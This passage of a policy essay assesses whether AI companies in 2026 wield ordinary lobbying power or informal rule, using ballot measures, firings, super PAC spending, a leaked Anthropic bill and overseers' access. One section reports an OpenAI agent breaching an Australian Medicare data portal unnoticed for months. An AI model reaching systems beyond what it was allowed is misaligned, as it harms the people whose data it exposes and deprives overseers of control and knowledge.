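Researchers should count these separately for each firm, because AI companies often want different things. They also need evidence of what a firm wants beyond its public statements, as they do with rulers.

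### Decisions the industry opposed

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, which AI companies need, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

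A vote against data centres does not by itself stop their construction. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Prologis, a property developer, was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, which reports have linked to Amazon Web Services. Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote. It argued that Trenton had already approved the project and that the company had spent more than $42 million in reliance on those approvals. Construction continued in the meantime (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*).

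Similarly, Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its zoning rules in October, but its planning commission voted five to none in November to approve a data centre because the developers had applied under the old rules.

These cases don't show that the votes were meaningless, because many legal systems protect anyone who has started building with a valid permit. The next application in Trenton will be more informative, now that the ban is in force. If the city finds a way to approve that project too, the ban will look like a façade.

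Courts have ruled both for and against developers. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a temporary ban on data centres, although the developer may sue again. In Maryland, a state judge agreed with developers that Frederick County voters could not hold a referendum on a data-centre zone, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*.

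Local votes could also make the industry look weaker than it is. Prologis is not a frontier AI firm. A company that loses in one town can often build in another, so losing in 40 places might do an AI firm little harm.

The better evidence is that Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting foreign access to its models, even at considerable cost. This is only one case, but it matters more to this indicator than all the local votes together.

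### What happened to opponents

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

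The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

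The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and a company can treat its staff badly without having any power over the government. The case is still relevant because staff are among the few people who can tell outsiders what happens inside an AI company. If others at OpenAI now avoid talking to evaluators, the firings will have weakened oversight whatever the reason for them. Researchers could ask evaluators whether their contacts have become more guarded.

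Politicians who oppose AI companies can face expensive campaigns. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two rival networks of super PACs that spent money on his primary. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

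Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

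So Bores's work on AI regulation drew opposition from one rich political network and support from an even richer one. His position was quite different from that of a politician who crossed Plahotniuc in Moldova. But the supporting network's money also came largely from the AI industry, and a legislator who annoyed both networks might have nobody to pay for a defence. An expensive attack on one politician can also frighten many people who never appear in the data. To detect that, researchers would need to check whether state legislators elsewhere have stopped proposing AI bills.

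In the best-known dispute of 2026 between an AI firm and a government, the government punished the firm. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

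Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" about how AI could concentrate power, and the warning applies to governments at least as much as to companies. If Anthropic had been ruling from behind the scenes, officials would hardly have dared to punish it, or would quickly have lost their jobs. But a government that can punish one company may still depend on another, and a dispute like this could make it more dependent on whichever rival accepts its terms.

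### What overseers can find out

The readings on independent knowledge are worse. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data that Anthropic had shared, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

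That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company with full control over its evaluators would presumably have prevented that. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR could form that judgment only because Anthropic gave it access, so the assessment shows what an overseer can learn with a firm's consent.

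The Australian government had no such access. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

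For about three months, a government didn't know that a foreign company's AI had broken into one of the government's systems. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that the company hid the breach, because it can take time to notice what an agent has done. Either way, nobody in the government could ask questions about the breach during those months.

Researchers should count what a company volunteers separately from what an overseer can make it reveal. A firm that published hundreds of pages every month would look very open, but it could still leave out the one fact a regulator needs. The regulator would then depend on the firm's goodwill to get it.

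The new Congress may provide a better test. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A subpoena is a legal order to produce evidence, so it doesn't depend on the companies' consent. If companies hand over documents that embarrass them, this indicator will improve a lot. Congress's power to investigate them will look weak if they delay for two years or turn over only harmless material.

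### Who writes the bill?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under its terms, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out, the government could block an AI model only if several conditions held:

1. The danger was foreseeable and imminent.
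2. It threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
3. It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. The Commerce Department persuaded a federal court.

No other agency could have suspended a model under the draft. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators would have had to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. AI companies could have paid the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result.

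Anthropic's AI bill angered many people who want strict AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

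Anthropic defended some parts of its draft bill and gave way on others. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the company had shown the text to a small number of congressional offices. He said that the damage thresholds came from existing California law and that, to prevent abuse, the government should have to meet a meaningful standard before it halts a model. But he promised to revise the wording on state laws and said it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

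Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue later, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He also points out that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator the company chose. If he is right, the company would have influenced both the text of the law and the evidence officials need to apply it.

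On 7 December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and accepted that the text should not have looked like a finished bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing, evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states.

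Companies and campaign groups often draft bills, partly because legislators' offices are small and the subjects are technical. Anthropic's draft looks like ordinary lobbying because it had a stronger competitor in Congress, critics could attack it, and the company retreated. Others seem to have been able to resist Amodei's later proposals too, since Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

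But the public could object only because somebody leaked the text. If the draft had stayed confidential until a member of Congress introduced it under his own name, critics would have seen it only as his bill. The true number of company drafts could therefore be higher than the known number.

Counting how many of a bill's words a company wrote would also be misleading, because the company could write most of the bill and lose the clause it cared about, or write only a single sentence that exempts its own products. Researchers would do better to identify the few provisions that affect a firm most and find out who wrote them.

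No data are available on how much AI companies' systems contribute to official assessments. Lobbying records don't cover economic forecasts like the ones Apex's AI produces in Hadshar's scenario. To measure this contribution, governments would have to record which company's AI helped prepare each important forecast or risk assessment, and how often officials checked the result with a competing system.

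### Can the industry's opponents win?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the super PACs' largest spending on a competitive race in November, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

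White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at combined election spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the following morning. The losing campaigns received $74.7 million and the winning ones $28.3 million. These totals are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because cryptocurrency groups spent about $64 million on a single defeat, the Ohio Senate race. Without that race, more of the money would have gone to winners than to losers.

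Overall win rates are even less useful, because a group can achieve almost any rate it likes by giving small amounts to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, separated the safe races from the competitive ones. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

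The AI networks also focused on the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A network that helps choose both parties' candidates may not care much who wins the general election. The same analysis found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new companies registered in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and election filings may not show where all the money went as a result.

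Opponents of data centres also won offices with power over them. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Democrats took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. Voters in Georgia and Maine elected governors who want to pause data centre construction. Ruddock adds that one issue rarely decides an election, and that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats overall. An industry that had mostly backed Republicans would have lost many races even if voters had not cared about AI.

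The industry is also divided. In Colorado, a Democrat defeated an incumbent whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. This was a victory for one group of AI donors, but researchers who treated the industry as a single actor would have to record it as both a win and a loss.

So candidates and measures that AI companies oppose can win. It is too early to say whether these victories will change what the companies do. If Georgia's new governor quietly drops the pause after taking office, her victory will count for much less on this indicator, unless she has a good reason.

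### Agreements before the meeting

The last indicator is the hardest to measure, because people who settle public decisions in private rarely disclose it. In Bengal, the best evidence was in Clive's letters. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so outsiders often have to rely on leaks and lawsuits.

Trenton again provides a small example. The city changed its zoning laws in 2025 to allow data centres and began approving the Prologis project that September. A neighbour appealed in April 2026. According to Prologis, the city kept issuing permits while it considered the appeal, which it rejected in June. The company sued the city after voters approved the ban. Some residents then asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis, though on opposite sides, "actually share a common goal" (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center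 ban after developer’s challenge*).

If the residents are right, the city could settle the lawsuit on terms that let construction finish. The ban would stay in the city charter, but it would not affect the project that many people had voted to stop. The city says it will defend the case. If it does settle, it might have an innocent reason, since it issued the permits and could lose. If the judge lets the residents take part, they could at least object to a deal.

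At the national level, most of the evidence suggests that government decisions are not settled privately with AI firms beforehand. Anthropic discussed its bill with a few congressional offices before it was public, but those discussions had not led to a law. The Commerce Department's June order caught the company unprepared, and its dispute with the Department of War went to court. If Anthropic had already agreed the terms of these decisions, it probably would have avoided both the surprise and the court case.

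Early meetings are not suspicious in themselves, because a regulator who never spoke to AI companies would write worse rules, including some that were impossible to follow. It would be more worrying if nobody else got a meeting, or if the formal decision almost never differed from what the company had wanted at the start. In a country where officials publish their diaries and consultation papers, researchers could compare a company's first request with the final rule. Officials may agree with a company simply because it is right, so researchers would also need to look at cases where the company's critics had made a strong argument.

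### Ordinary lobbying or informal rule?

A firm that lobbies and a firm that rules may both write draft laws, meet ministers and spend millions on elections. They differ mostly in what happens when somebody refuses them.

| Indicator | Ordinary lobbying | Informal rule | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unwelcome decisions | The firm loses some things it badly wants, and obeys | It loses only what it can spare, or ignores the decision | Lobbying, though cities may not enforce every ban |
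| 2. Cost of opposition | Opponents keep their jobs or find other backers | Opponents lose their posts, and others fall silent | Mostly lobbying; the OpenAI firings are disputed |
| 3. Independent knowledge | Overseers can force the firm to reveal facts | Overseers know what the firm chooses to tell them | Closer to informal rule |
| 4. Authorship | Its draft competes with others, and critics can change it | Officials have no other text or analysis | Lobbying for bills; unknown for AI advice |
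| 5. Electoral defeats | Its opponents win and then change policy | They lose, or win and change nothing | Lobbying so far; policy effects still to come |
| 6. Prior settlement | Talks come early, but the result is open | The formal body approves what others have agreed | Mostly lobbying, on thin evidence |

No single indicator is enough to identify informal rule. A company might win every important decision for several years because it was popular and its proposals were good, much as Botswana's ruling party could keep winning elections without much cheating. The evidence would be strong if a firm kept getting its way on important matters after a change of government, officials who resisted it lost their posts, and nobody could independently check its claims. Drafting bills and spending money on campaigns would add little, because companies without much power do both.

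By this standard, the evidence from 2026 fits ordinary lobbying by a rich and divided industry. AI companies lost votes, spent heavily on losing candidates and withdrew parts of their proposals. One part of the federal government forced a leading company to stop offering its best products, and another department punished the same company for refusing the department's terms. None of this looks like Moldova under Plahotniuc, where someone else would sign what the president refused to sign.

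Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which has more power over AI companies than most countries do because several of the largest are based there. The East India Company similarly answered to the government in London while it ruled territory in India. The indicators might look very different in a small country that bought its tax software, medical advice and cyber defences from one foreign supplier, but nobody has collected that data.

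The poor reading on independent knowledge is especially important because the other five indicators depend on it. Researchers can't count the decisions a firm disobeyed if nobody outside the firm knows about them. They also can't tell who wrote a forecast if the ministry keeps no record of which AI it used. If companies gained more control over what outsiders could learn, the other readings might even seem to improve, since there would be fewer firings, leaks and lawsuits to report.
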